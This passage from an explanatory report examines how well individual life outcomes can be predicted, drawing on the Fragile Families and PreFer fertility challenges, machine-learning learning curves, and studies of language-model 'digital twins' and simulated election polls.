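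For 31% of outcomes, the winning model did worse than the one-variable regression, even though it had been chosen over that regression. For waist size, for example, the winning model had an R² of 0.40 and the regression had 0.48. The researchers attribute such results to the difficulty of picking the best of many models with so few families. These cases show learning error directly, because the best possible use of the data can never be less accurate than a simpler use of the same data, or than guessing the average. Some of the shortfall may be chance in the scoring, but at least some of these models were below the ceiling for their task.

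### Why scales are easier to predict than single answers

The median R² was 0.06 for scales and 0.02 for other outcomes. A randomly chosen scale is more predictable than a randomly chosen other outcome 66% of the time. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this, because chance influences on single answers tend to cancel out when several answers are combined. For example, one bad exam affects a girl's mathematics grade more than it affects her grades across most of her classes.

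Averaging several answers could make a forecaster much more accurate, even if she learns nothing new about the family. Suppose a lasting condition accounts for 10% of the variation between families in each answer about money problems, and one-off accidents account for the rest. A forecaster who can explain half the variation in the lasting condition has an R² of 0.05 on any single answer. If she predicts the average of 11 answers and the accidents are independent, the variance due to accidents falls from 0.9 to about 0.08, while the variance due to the lasting condition stays at 0.1. Her R² is then 0.05 / (0.1 + 0.08), or about 0.28.

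The Challenge's results have a similar pattern. The best R² was 0.23 for the material hardship scale, which averages 11 answers, and 0.05 for eviction, one of the troubles that the scale covers. But across all 484 outcomes, the advantage of scales was much smaller than in the calculation, and many single answers were more predictable than the typical scale. One likely reason is that the accidents are not independent, since a parent who loses a job may miss the rent and the electricity bill in the same month. The lasting condition can also change over six years.

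Outcomes that concerned only a parent were more predictable than those that concerned only the teenager, with a median R² of 0.11 against 0.02. Earlier interviews had covered more of the parents' outcomes, which made them easier to predict, but the gap remained when the researchers analyzed previously covered and new outcomes separately. Adults may have more settled lives than 15-year-olds, though the study can't rule out other explanations.

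### What the survey missed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed families from the Challenge to find out why its predictions had failed. Their paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, is the published version of the working paper that divided prediction error into irreducible error and learning error. A team of 16 researchers held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. They chose many children whose grades at 15 had been far above or far below what the Challenge's most accurate model predicted, and some whose grades it had predicted well. The lead interviewer did not know the child's grades or the prediction, to avoid steering the conversation.

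Bella, as the researchers call her, had a fairly secure early childhood. Her parents had both finished high school and had steady jobs, and they married soon after her birth. Then, after the last interview the models could use, her father died unexpectedly. Her mother became depressed, and Bella was left largely without a parent. By 15 she was getting into fights and struggling in class, and she later dropped out of school.

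The event that affected Charles was much smaller. He attended an online school and usually worked in the family dining room, where his parents could see him. In the term for which the survey recorded his grades, he had moved to the basement and often played video games instead of working. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, and he reported 1.75. When his mother realised, she ended the arrangement, and his grades recovered.

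Both events happened between age 9 and age 15, so no questionnaire at age 9 could have recorded them. The survey measured Charles during one unusual term, and by his own account he earned top grades in every later year. A prediction of his average grades over several years would probably have been much more accurate. Averaging would have helped less with Bella, whose life had changed permanently.

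In other cases the relevant fact already existed when the interviewers visited, but they did not ask about it. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, which might reasonably have lowered a model's prediction if the data had included it. But an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that let her enrol at a better school. They later converted their basement so that she and her mother could move in. The model predicted an average of 3.04, and Lola reported 3.75. Data on how much help she had from people outside her home might have improved the prediction.

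A third group of failures came from questions that were too coarse. At age 9 Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the most negative of the four answers. In her interview she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. The model treated her like every other child who gave the same answer and predicted an average of 2.71, but she reported 1.25.

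These stories are plausible explanations, but they depend on hindsight. The lead interviewer did not know how each child had done at school, but the families did, and people who know how things turned out tend to remember events that fit. Some children who lose a parent continue to do well at school. To know how much a father's death should change a prediction, a modeler would need to compare many children who had lost a father with similar children who had not. Because the researchers chose many of the families whose children's outcomes had been predicted badly, we can't tell from the interviews what share of all the error came from each source.

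The factors that mattered were often specific to one child. A wealthy family from another state had mentored one boy, and a landlord had built a home gym in the basement for another. A survey can't include a question about every such circumstance, and the researchers did not find a short list of missing questions that would have fixed the predictions.

Adding questions also makes the learning problem harder. If each of the survey's 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. No modeler could estimate the average outcome for each combination from past cases. In a more manageable example from Lundberg and colleagues, an expert narrows the list to 1,000 variables and decides that only single variables and pairs matter. That still leaves 500,500 numbers to estimate from a few thousand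 families. Machine learning can find a useful approximation, but it can't be expected to get all those numbers right.

### What a far better modeler could change

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* argues that the Challenge could reveal a limit on predictability itself only if two conditions held. First, the methods would have to be varied enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the best model to come close to the best possible use of the information. Second, the low accuracy could not be the result of missing measurements or a poorly defined outcome. The 160 teams certainly used varied methods, but the data had several times as many variables as families, and the interviews turned up relevant facts that nobody had recorded. The scores therefore show how well existing methods could use this survey to predict outcomes for individual families over six years.

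A far more capable modeler given the same files might reduce the learning error by drawing on knowledge from elsewhere, such as a much better theory of how children develop. That knowledge could make up for many of the missing training cases, because the modeler would already know which of the 500,500 numbers were close to zero. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone has such knowledge today, and doubt whether anyone ever will. Nobody has measured how much of the remaining 81% of the variation in grades is learning error, so the possible improvement is unknown. Such knowledge could not reduce irreducible error, such as the error from Charles's move to the basement.

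With more information, the modeler would face a different and probably easier task. The organisers had removed genetic and geographic data to protect the families' privacy. A modeler that could check on the children every year would also have learned of any death or move soon after it happened. Cantrell and colleagues point out that social services often need predictions only weeks or months ahead. They expect accuracy to fall as the horizon lengthens, but say researchers still have to find out how quickly. We therefore can't simply convert a result for six years into one for six months, or for the ten years of a treaty.

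The people in the survey also differ from those who make most collective decisions. The families were poorer than average and had less certain lives, and adolescence is a particularly changeable time. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites a study by Zheng and Cheng of people in their 40s, which reached an R² of 0.53 for hourly wages, although total income and employment remained hard to predict. Most ministers and generals are at least that old, and many have long public records, so their choices may be easier to predict than a teenager's grades, at least in ordinary circumstances.

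In one respect, the survey made prediction easier than it would be in practice. The models were trained and tested on children of the same generation at the same age, so the patterns they learned could not go out of date. A modeler judging a new treaty from the record of older ones would not have that advantage.

The step from individuals to societies is the largest. A country's average school grades and total births can be steady even if nobody can predict the individual cases. A death like that of Bella's father makes no visible difference to national exam results. But some collective decisions depend on only a few people, so the unexpected death of a prime minister might decide whether a treaty survives.

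## What more data and computation add

A modeler can try to improve poor predictions of people by learning from more people, recording more facts about each person, using a better algorithm, or taking measurements closer to the event. More people and better algorithms lower only the learning error, while more facts and later measurements can lower the irreducible error.

A standard identity in probability gives the value of a new fact. Let *Y* be the outcome, *X* everything the modeler already measures and *Z* the new fact. The irreducible error falls from the average of Var(*Y* | *X*) to the average of Var(*Y* | *X*, *Z*), and the size of the drop is

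E[Var(E[*Y* | *X*, *Z*] | *X*)].

A new fact lowers the irreducible error by the variance of the true chances among cases that looked identical before. In the earlier treaty example, the opposition's views split a 70% chance into 95% and 20%. The variance of those chances is 0.125, and the best expected Brier score fell by exactly that amount. Variance can't be negative, so a new fact never raises the irreducible error, though it can raise the learning error.

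### The Dutch fertility challenge

The most thorough test of these improvements is PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands), a competition whose results Sivak and colleagues published in September 2026. Entrants used data up to the end of 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023.

In the first phase, 147 researchers in 41 teams submitted 69 working models based on a national survey. The survey had more than 30,000 variables, on topics like health, values, relationships and plans for children, but the organisers knew the outcome for only 1,382 people. In the second phase, 12 teams worked with government registers covering the whole population, including about 5.9 million people in the age range. The registers recorded income, jobs, education, housing and marriages, and linked people to their relatives, neighbours, colleagues and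 classmates.

The organisers scored the models with the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who actually had one. Recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model identified. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, which gives an F1 of 0.76 (a perfect model scores 1). The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 of 0.59.

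F1 can mislead because it depends on the probability above which a model predicts a birth. On the register data, the winner scored about three times as high as a simple regression on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children, but part of that gap came from the choice of cut-off. The winning team had chosen the cut-off that maximised F1, whereas the regression predicted a birth only when the probability exceeded 50%. As a result, the regression scored 0.19, lower than a rule that predicted a child for everyone. That rule would score 0.26, with 100% recall and 15% precision.

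R², which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was 0.15 for the simple regression, 0.35 for the best register model and 0.53 for the best survey model. Births are therefore much more predictable than most outcomes in the Fragile Families data, where the median R² was 0.03.

### A question about intentions against four million people

Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people about their plans. Sivak and colleagues built a single variable from respondents' answers about whether they expected to have more children and how soon they hoped to have the next one. A regression on this variable alone had an F1 of 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted survey models beat it. When the organisers removed all information about intentions from the winning model, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.65, even though it still had thousands of other variables.

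The scores of 0.76 and 0.59 are not directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. The organisers knew the outcome for people who reported a new baby before leaving the survey, but they usually had to drop people who left without reporting one, because those people might have had a baby later. As a result, 22% of the survey sample had a child, compared with 15% of the register population. A high F1 is easier to reach when the outcome is more common, and even predicting a child for everyone would score 0.36 in the survey sample.

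To correct for this, Sivak and colleagues looked up the missing outcomes in the registers and retrained the winning survey model on a sample with the right share of births. Its F1 fell to 0.68. When they also removed some births from the test group to bring the share there to 15%, F1 fell to 0.63. The margin of error for that figure is 0.56 to 0.69, so by this measure the survey's remaining lead over the registers could be due to chance.

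A test of both models on the same survey respondents gave a clearer result. The survey model did better, with a Brier score of 0.09 against the register model's 0.12, a larger difference than sampling error would explain. The test slightly disadvantaged the register model, which was trained on the whole population rather than on the kind of people who answer surveys. Even so, a model trained on fewer than 1,700 people did at least as well as one trained on about four million.

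The register model scored 0.59 when trained on its larger sample and 0.50 when trained on only as many people as the survey model. Using more than two thousand times as many people therefore added 0.09 to its score, while information about intentions added 0.11 to the survey model's score.

### Why more people soon stop helping

A learning curve shows how a model's accuracy changes as it learns from more cases. Ordinary regression shows why such curves flatten. If the outcome really is a weighted sum of *k* variables plus noise, the learning error after *n* cases is roughly

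σ²*k*/*n*,

where σ² is the irreducible error. With 100 variables and 1,000 cases, the learning error is about 10% as large as the irreducible error. With 100,000 cases it is 0.1% as large, and further cases can barely improve the prediction.

The winning PreFer models were ensembles of decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules. They can learn more complicated patterns than a regression and need more cases to do so, but they too gained little from additional data beyond about 100,000 people for the register model and about 1,000 for the survey model. In *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility*, Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues (2025) had records for 6.9 million people and tried to predict who would move to another municipality within about four years. Accuracy also stopped improving there, before they had used records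 for 500,000 people.

A flat curve shows only that one algorithm has learned about as much as it can from one set of facts. If the algorithm can't represent the true pattern, its curve will flatten while its error is still above the irreducible level, and a more flexible algorithm might keep improving. This is why Cantrell and colleagues expect flexible models to gain more from registers than from surveys.

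One of PreFer's experiments suggests that training on a very large sample can improve predictions, though the gain was small and may be noise. The organisers added the register model's predictions to a version of the winning survey model. When the register model used only the kinds of facts also found in the survey, training it on 50,000 or even 500,000 people brought no improvement. Training it on all four million raised the combined model's F1 from 0.63 to 0.65, and including the registers' additional facts raised it to 0.68. The test group had only 395 people, of whom about 88 had a child, so a gain of 0.02 could come from correctly identifying two or three more parents.

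### Better algorithms

Hopes for better algorithms rose when a Danish team applied a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to the life histories of a whole country. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes their model, life2vec, which represented each person's health and employment records from 2008 to 2015 as a sequence of events, much as a language model represents a sentence as a sequence of words. One task was to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the following four years. On a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, life2vec scored 0.41, about 11% better than the older methods it was compared with.

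Savcisens and colleagues contrasted this result with the Fragile Families Challenge and concluded that detailed data make accurate individual predictions possible. But a score of 0.41 is still far below a perfect 1. The older methods came fairly close to 0.41 using the same records, so most of the accuracy seems to have come from the data. The researchers also credited the dataset with much of the model's versatility.

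PreFer included a transformer of the same kind, trained on about 19 million life histories. It scored 0.57, slightly below the winning decision trees' 0.59. A language model that one team had fine-tuned (trained further) on "books of life", written summaries of people's records, also scored 0.57. In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues report that this approach beat a simple demographic benchmark and improved when each book included a prediction from a decision-tree model. In the version submitted to PreFer, most of the score came from that prediction.

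Another PreFer entry gave the language model the winning model's predicted probabilities, but it scored only 0.50. Copying those predictions would have scored 0.59. Because the language model had more information than the winner, its lower score is a clear case of learning error.

These results are weak evidence of what much more computation could achieve. The language model had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and memory limits restricted each book of life to about three pages. The secure computer that held the registers provided about 1,200 hours on machines with four graphics processors each. One team abandoned a neural network designed for social ties because of such constraints. Other evidence suggests that algorithms weren't the main obstacle. Combining models didn't help, and the five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child.

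Language models have done better in other studies. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter model on the histories of about 65,000 Germans and used it to predict the next event in each person's life. It predicted the right type of event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best rival, an ensemble of decision trees. When the person's age at the event also had to be right, the figures were 35.3% and 15.0%. *LABOR-LLM* (2024) found that a fine-tuned language model predicted a worker's next occupation better than all earlier models.

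A language model has already learned from ordinary text that an apprenticeship tends to lead to a vocational certificate. It therefore needs fewer life histories to learn the same pattern, and its learning error is lower. A far more capable modeler might gain a larger advantage of the same kind from a better theory of human development. But the size of the improvement in Liu and colleagues' study may be partly due to weak rival models. Liu and colleagues report that these models failed to learn even that the start of military service is almost always followed by its end.

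In the Swedish study by Stark and colleagues, a small language model's advantage over logistic regression depended on the measure. The language model's average precision across all possible cut-offs was 0.467 and the regression's was 0.409, while random guessing would score 0.136. But both models scored 0.732 when the researchers averaged the share of movers and the share of non-movers that each classified correctly.

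Developers train tabular foundation models, a newer approach, on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. The models can then use the past cases in a new table to make predictions without further training. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the first version of one such model, TabPFN, could handle about 1,000 rows in 2023, and the 2026 version can handle a million. That is close to the size of a national register. Cantrell and colleagues think these models might predict life outcomes better than the methods they tested, but consider the question open.

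Models can also use more computation on each prediction by reasoning at length before they answer. *Flattening Sociological Reasoning in LLMs in Life Outcome Inference* tested three reasoning models on predicting how much education 1,949 people from the Fragile Families study had at age 22. The predictions clustered around the most common outcomes and understated how many people ended up with much more or less education than their parents. Some clustering is correct when information is poor, because the best possible predictions vary less than the outcomes do, and their variance as a share of the outcomes' variance equals R². But a model that underestimates movement between generations has probably also learned something wrong about the population.

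### More facts, and fresher ones

Longer histories usually improve predictions. The *Life Sequence Transformer*, a 2025 model of people's careers built from administrative records, predicted later events better from ten years of someone's past than from one. In the Swedish study, adding a record of yearly changes to a snapshot of each person raised a neural network's average precision from 0.348 to 0.429. This gain was larger than the gain from replacing logistic regression with a language model.

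Large samples can't make up for uninformative facts. In *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, Breen and Seltzer used the 1940 census records of 121,000 American men, all born in 1910 and dead between the ages of 65 and 95, to predict how long each would live. A combination of seven machine-learning algorithms accounted for only 1.3% of the variation in age at death. College graduates lived nearly three years longer than men with only elementary schooling, but ages at death within each group spread over more than 25 years.

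The Danish death predictions used a different measure of accuracy, so the two results can't be compared directly. The tasks were also very different. Life2vec used medical records up to the day before the four-year period began, whereas Breen and Seltzer's facts were at least 35 years old when the first man in the sample died.

PreFer shows the effect of recent information within a single dataset. The best register model's recall was highest for people who had a child in early 2021 and fell over the three years, most steeply in the first few months. Most women who gave birth before October 2021 were already pregnant when the data ended, and a recent move or marriage may already have been a sign of it. The survey's question about intentions had a separate answer for people who were expecting a child, so part of the question's predictive strength came from detecting existing pregnancies.

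A modeler that updated its records every month would learn of most pregnancies long before the birth, which would help a hospital plan its summer staffing. Martin and colleagues describe film forecasters who similarly learn from a movie's opening weekend.

### A simulated ceiling

Births are unusual among life outcomes because medical research has measured some of the chance involved. Sivak and colleagues used this research to estimate how accurately births could be predicted. They created a simulated population from the answers of 1,231 women in the survey. Each simulated woman had an age, a partner or no partner, and a fixed intention about whether to have a child within three years. Women who had a partner and wanted a child tried to conceive every month. Chance determined whether they succeeded and whether the pregnancy ended in a live birth. Women who had a partner but didn't want a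 child had one only if contraception failed, and women without a partner never had one.

How much luck matters depends on how fertile a couple is. A couple who started trying in January 2021 had about 27 months to conceive if they were to have a baby by the end of 2023. If their chance of conceiving was 20% a month, the probability that they never did was 0.2%. If it was 5% a month, the probability was 25%. Even if a modeler knew exactly what the less fertile couple wanted, its prediction that they would have a baby by then would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

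The organisers then trained a regression on the simulated women's ages, partnerships and intentions. Only these factors and chance affected the outcome, so they treated the regression's score as a ceiling. If contraceptive failure caused 1% of births, the ceiling was an F1 of 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If it caused 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned, the ceilings were 0.86 and 0.88.

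The best real survey model matched the simulated ceiling of 91% for precision. Its recall was 66%, compared with a ceiling of between 83% and 98%. Measured by F1, chance in the simulation accounts for between a quarter and three fifths of the gap between that model and a perfect score.

The true ceiling for the teams' data may be lower, because the simulation leaves out the ways real people change their minds, put off trying, separate, fall ill and lose their jobs. In the survey, intentions were also less reliable the further ahead they reached. People who hoped for a child within three years were less likely to have one in that time than people who hoped for one within one or two. The figures for the registers are especially optimistic because they assume that the modeler knows everyone's intentions, which the registers don't record.

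The true ceiling may be higher for a modeler with better data. The simulation treats every difference in fertility between couples of the same age as luck, but some of these differences have genetic or environmental causes that doctors might be able to measure. Unplanned births are not all random either, since some result from using contraception incorrectly or not at all, which is more common in some groups than in others. Sivak and colleagues argue that predicting conception precisely would require biological data on each monthly cycle, which will probably remain unavailable. That is reasonable to assume for demographers, but a modeler far more capable than any human might find ways to collect or infer such data.

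### Whether anyone can know the ceiling

*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2025) argues that nobody can know when all the reducible error in a prediction has been eliminated. It divides prediction error into four parts: error from poor measurement of the facts, from poor measurement of the outcome, from a model that doesn't capture the true relationship between them, and from chance. Only the error from chance is irreducible. To show that an outcome is unpredictable in itself, a researcher would have to eliminate the other three, which would require perfect measurements of every relevant fact in the world. Until then, researchers can only show that an outcome is unpredictable from particular information.

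Under the identity for the value of a new fact, the gain from an unmeasured fact depends on how the true chances differ among cases that now look alike, which existing data can't reveal. Even if many teams agree and every learning curve is flat, a single new measurement could still remove most of the remaining error. Researchers who had only the registers might have concluded that births were about as predictable as they could be, but asking people about their intentions would have proved them wrong.

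This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' advice to estimate the ceiling before spending more on better methods. The two are compatible if the ceiling applies to a fixed set of records, because it is then reasonable to ask whether a better algorithm would help. A ceiling that holds for all possible records requires a theory of how the outcome comes about. Reproductive biology provides part of such a theory for births, and the resulting ceiling is only as reliable as the biology. Nobody has a comparable theory of why governments break promises.

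Yan and Rahal suggest that life trajectories may one day be trivial to predict, but their reasoning is equally consistent with almost all the remaining error being irreducible chance. They also accept that chance matters more the further ahead one predicts, and give the example that a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than her vote three elections from now.

### Health records, genes and private messages

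PreFer's teams had no medical records from the registers, no genetic data and no access to people's conversations. Medical records might improve predictions, since life2vec predicted deaths better for people with more health events on record. Sivak and colleagues expect limited gains from genetic data, because known genetic effects on fertility are typically small.

According to a forum summary of Wolfram's *Large language models predict cognition and education*, teachers' assessments alone accounted for 62% of the variation in children's IQ scores at age 11. Adding genetic scores and a language model's analysis of a short essay by each child raised this to 70%. The teachers had spent months with the children and had already noticed most of what the other sources could reveal. The study also estimated ability at the time of the essay, which is easier than predicting what a child will do years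 later.

There is no comparable test of private communications, so any estimate of their value is an extrapolation. The extrapolation is fairly short for births, because messages between partners would probably reveal who was trying for a child, who was undecided and whose relationship was failing. With this information, a modeler might approach the simulated ceiling of 0.86 to 0.94, and with detailed medical data it might exceed that ceiling. It would still have to learn how private remarks relate to later behaviour, and a good score on one population might not carry over to another. Nickel argues in *No free delivery service* that the usual method of testing a model on held-back data lacks justification for many tasks in complex social systems when the data were collected passively, as messages would be.

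Applying these results to treaties is a much bigger extrapolation. History contains nothing like 100,000 comparable treaties, so more cases aren't available. A better algorithm could draw on everything ever written about diplomacy, but how much that would help is unknown. The births data suggest that knowing what the people in charge intend would help most, and a modeler might learn this from the private messages of ministers and generals. This would improve a forecast for next year more than a forecast for the tenth year. Even people with no reason to lie can be wrong about what they will do. In the Dutch survey, 12 of the 337 women with partners who said they didn't expect another child had one within three years.

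## Language models as stand-ins for people

The models that predicted births and school grades learned a pattern linking recorded facts to later outcomes. A modeler could instead simulate the people involved, put the simulated people in a situation and watch what they do. This approach is attractive for treaties, where past cases are scarce, because the modeler could test a good imitation of the people in charge in any number of situations.

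Researchers now build such imitations from language models. In the simplest version, they describe someone's age, sex, education and politics in a prompt (the text a model receives before it responds) and ask the model to answer a question as that person would. Richer prompts include a long interview transcript or the person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Researchers can also fine-tune the model on real people's answers, as one PreFer team did with written life histories. They call the result a generative agent, or a digital twin if it imitates one particular person. Researchers can instead ask a language model directly how likely a treaty is to survive, but that is a different method that doesn't simulate people.

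### How consistently people repeat themselves

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known agents of this kind. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and views on society. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, along with a personality test and several economic games played for real money. They repeated the survey, test and games two weeks later.

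Comparing participants' repeated answers with their original ones shows how consistent people are, which is a useful yardstick for a simulation. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the study's well-known score of 85% was a ratio. The agents were 85% as accurate as the participants' own repeated answers, and agents that knew only a person's demographics already reached about 70%.

Park and colleagues later revised the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reported the raw accuracy on the survey.

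| Method of prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Agent with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Agent with interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' interviews and answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Guessing the most common answer already scores 75% of the value in the last row, the person's own consistency. A more informative measure is the share of the gap between that guess and the person's own consistency that an agent closes. The agent given demographics closes about a twentieth of the gap, and the agent given interview and survey answers closes two thirds.

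A far more capable modeler might exceed the retest figure, because a person's earlier answer is itself affected by chance. Suppose a woman would say yes to a question on nine days out of ten. Her earlier answer will match her later one 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a modeler who always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time.

The interviews didn't improve predictions in the economic games, in which participants made decisions such as how much money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for the agents with interviews and survey answers, 0.27 for those with only demographics and 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21, so there was some room for improvement. The agents tended to choose whatever would earn the most, which real players often didn't. This is discouraging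 for anyone who wants to simulate a government, whose choices have consequences that survey answers lack.

### An average, a spread and a person

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, distinguish between matching the average answer to a question, matching how widely the answers spread, and matching each person's answer. If a modeler predicted every answer in a town correctly and then shuffled the predictions among the residents, the average and the spread would still be correct, but the predictions for individuals would be useless. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 papers that used simulated respondents. In 35 of them the researchers checked only averages, and in just 6 they compared predictions with each person's answers to several questions.

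The simulations predict averages best, though these predictions are still fairly rough. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies on people who had already answered more than 500 questions, and asked a digital twin of each person the same new questions. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). A random sample of about ten people would have been roughly as accurate.

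Models built to simulate populations can do better on questions from familiar surveys. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a model that predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On questions withheld from training but taken from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, a small improvement on the statistical model's 5.1%.

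The simulated answers usually vary too little. Peng and colleagues found that the twins varied less than the humans on 154 of the 164 outcomes. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found the same narrowing in ordinary statistical models, which suggests that the task is part of the cause. As with the predictions of people's education, the best guesses from poor information vary less than the people do. A modeler can get a realistic spread by drawing each answer at random from the estimated probabilities, but this makes the predictions for individuals worse.

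Fine-tuning had a similar effect in Peng and colleagues' data. According to Ahn and colleagues, it raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the twins became worse at predicting how a particular person would answer a particular question.

Language models can match people's average behavior but still miss its distribution. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models against an unpublished 2010 experiment on instant noodle purchases in Korea, which the models were unlikely to have seen. The models reproduced reasonably well how purchases changed from one condition to another. But none of them matched the distribution of the number of packs people bought better than a baseline that ignored the conditions.

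The evidence for language models as stand-ins is weakest for predicting a particular person's answers. On Peng and colleagues' accuracy measure, random answers scored 0.629. Digital twins, which are language models given data about a specific person, scored 0.748 with the person's full record and 0.746 with only demographics. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734. Within a typical question, the twins' answers correlated with the humans' at about 0.20, an R² of 0.04.

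People's inconsistency explains only part of this failure. Ahn and colleagues analysed a related dataset in which about 2,000 people had answered the same questions twice, and found that 61% of the variation between people on a question was stable. The twins accounted for 5.3% of the variation, or about 9% of the stable part. A simple regression on the same personal records accounted for 15%. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question, but its score shows that the language model failed to use information in the records, and this part of the shortfall is learning error.

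These results seem to contradict those of Park and colleagues, whose agents learned a lot about individuals. The newer model may explain some of the difference, although GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1 on Peng and colleagues' data. It probably matters more how closely the new questions resembled the information the models had been given. Park and colleagues' interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten more, even after the researchers had removed overlapping questions. Peng and colleagues asked about quite different matters, such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. Ahn and colleagues found the same contrast within one dataset. The twins captured about a quarter of the stable differences in how people answered particular questions about support for policies, but less than 1%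 on other topics.

A minister's speeches on arms control may help a simulation predict her next vote on the subject, but they may reveal little about how she would behave if a rival offered her a place in a new government.

### Choices and experiments

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an open language model on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In many of the experiments, participants chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. The resulting model, also called Centaur, read the instructions and a participant's choices so far, and then predicted the next one. For participants left out of the training data, it typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice they made, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for the original language model.

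Centaur also predicted choices well in some unfamiliar experiments, including one that replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. When it played whole games, with its own choices fed back to it, it reproduced the mixture of strategies found among human players. *Nature* published the work as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

That title is controversial. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and so isn't a theory of cognition. A modeler who only wants accurate predictions might not care, but without a mechanism it is hard to know in advance where the predictions will fail. Digital twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur performed worse than twins built on a general-purpose model. They suggest that Centaur's older base model or their own formatting may be the cause.

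Language models are better at predicting an experiment's average results. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. They had GPT-4 simulate people who saw different messages, then compared the simulated groups to predict each message's effect. Across 469 effects, the predictions correlated strongly with the real results and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation remained high for experiments that became public only after GPT-4's training data ended. The correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, but comparable to those of experts' pooled forecasts.

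Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that the effects GPT-4 predicted were about twice their real size. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, even the best-informed agents overstated effects by a median factor of 4.9. Part of the overstatement arises because researchers usually divide an effect by the spread of answers, and simulated answers have a narrow spread. A campaign could use such a model to choose the more persuasive of two messages, but not to estimate how many votes the message would win.

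### The 2026 elections

Past elections are a poor test of a language model because it may have read the results. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a fairer test, run five weeks before the American elections of November 2026. Verasight's researchers created 1,000 simulated voters for each of 14 states with competitive Senate races and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol how each would vote. The predicted margins were typically off by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The simulation correctly predicted 9 of the 14 winners, and the polls correctly predicted 10.

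Verasight sells conventional surveys, so it had an interest in the result. Also, 14 races are too few to show reliably which method is better. Both methods overestimated the Republicans, the simulation by 5.7 points on average and the polls by 3.8. Without these average errors, the typical miss would have been about 6 points for the simulation and 5 for the polls. The simulation therefore came fairly close to the polls in accuracy, but it relied on real surveys and the 2024 results to make its imaginary electorate realistic.

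Simulated voters can also be far off on average. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave simulated voters biographies, memories of major events and recent news before asking them about the House elections. These additions moved the estimate towards the Democrats, the direction the polls suggested, but much too far. The simulated Democratic lead was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

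A reasonable overall estimate may hide large errors that happen to cancel out. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports an earlier set of tests in which the overall error was 6.6 points, but the error was 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans. The model's estimates for both parties' supporters were too close to an even split. If turnout in one party rose sharply, the errors would no longer offset each other in the same way.

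### From separate answers to joint decisions

A survey answer is one of the easiest things about a person to simulate. The answer, or at least the opinion behind it, already exists when the modeler predicts it, so later events can't change it. Respondents also answer separately, so a mistake about one of them doesn't affect predictions about the others. A government's decision to leave a treaty in its seventh year is harder to predict because the ministers will be responding to events that haven't happened yet and to one another, so a mistake about one minister can lead to mistakes about the rest.

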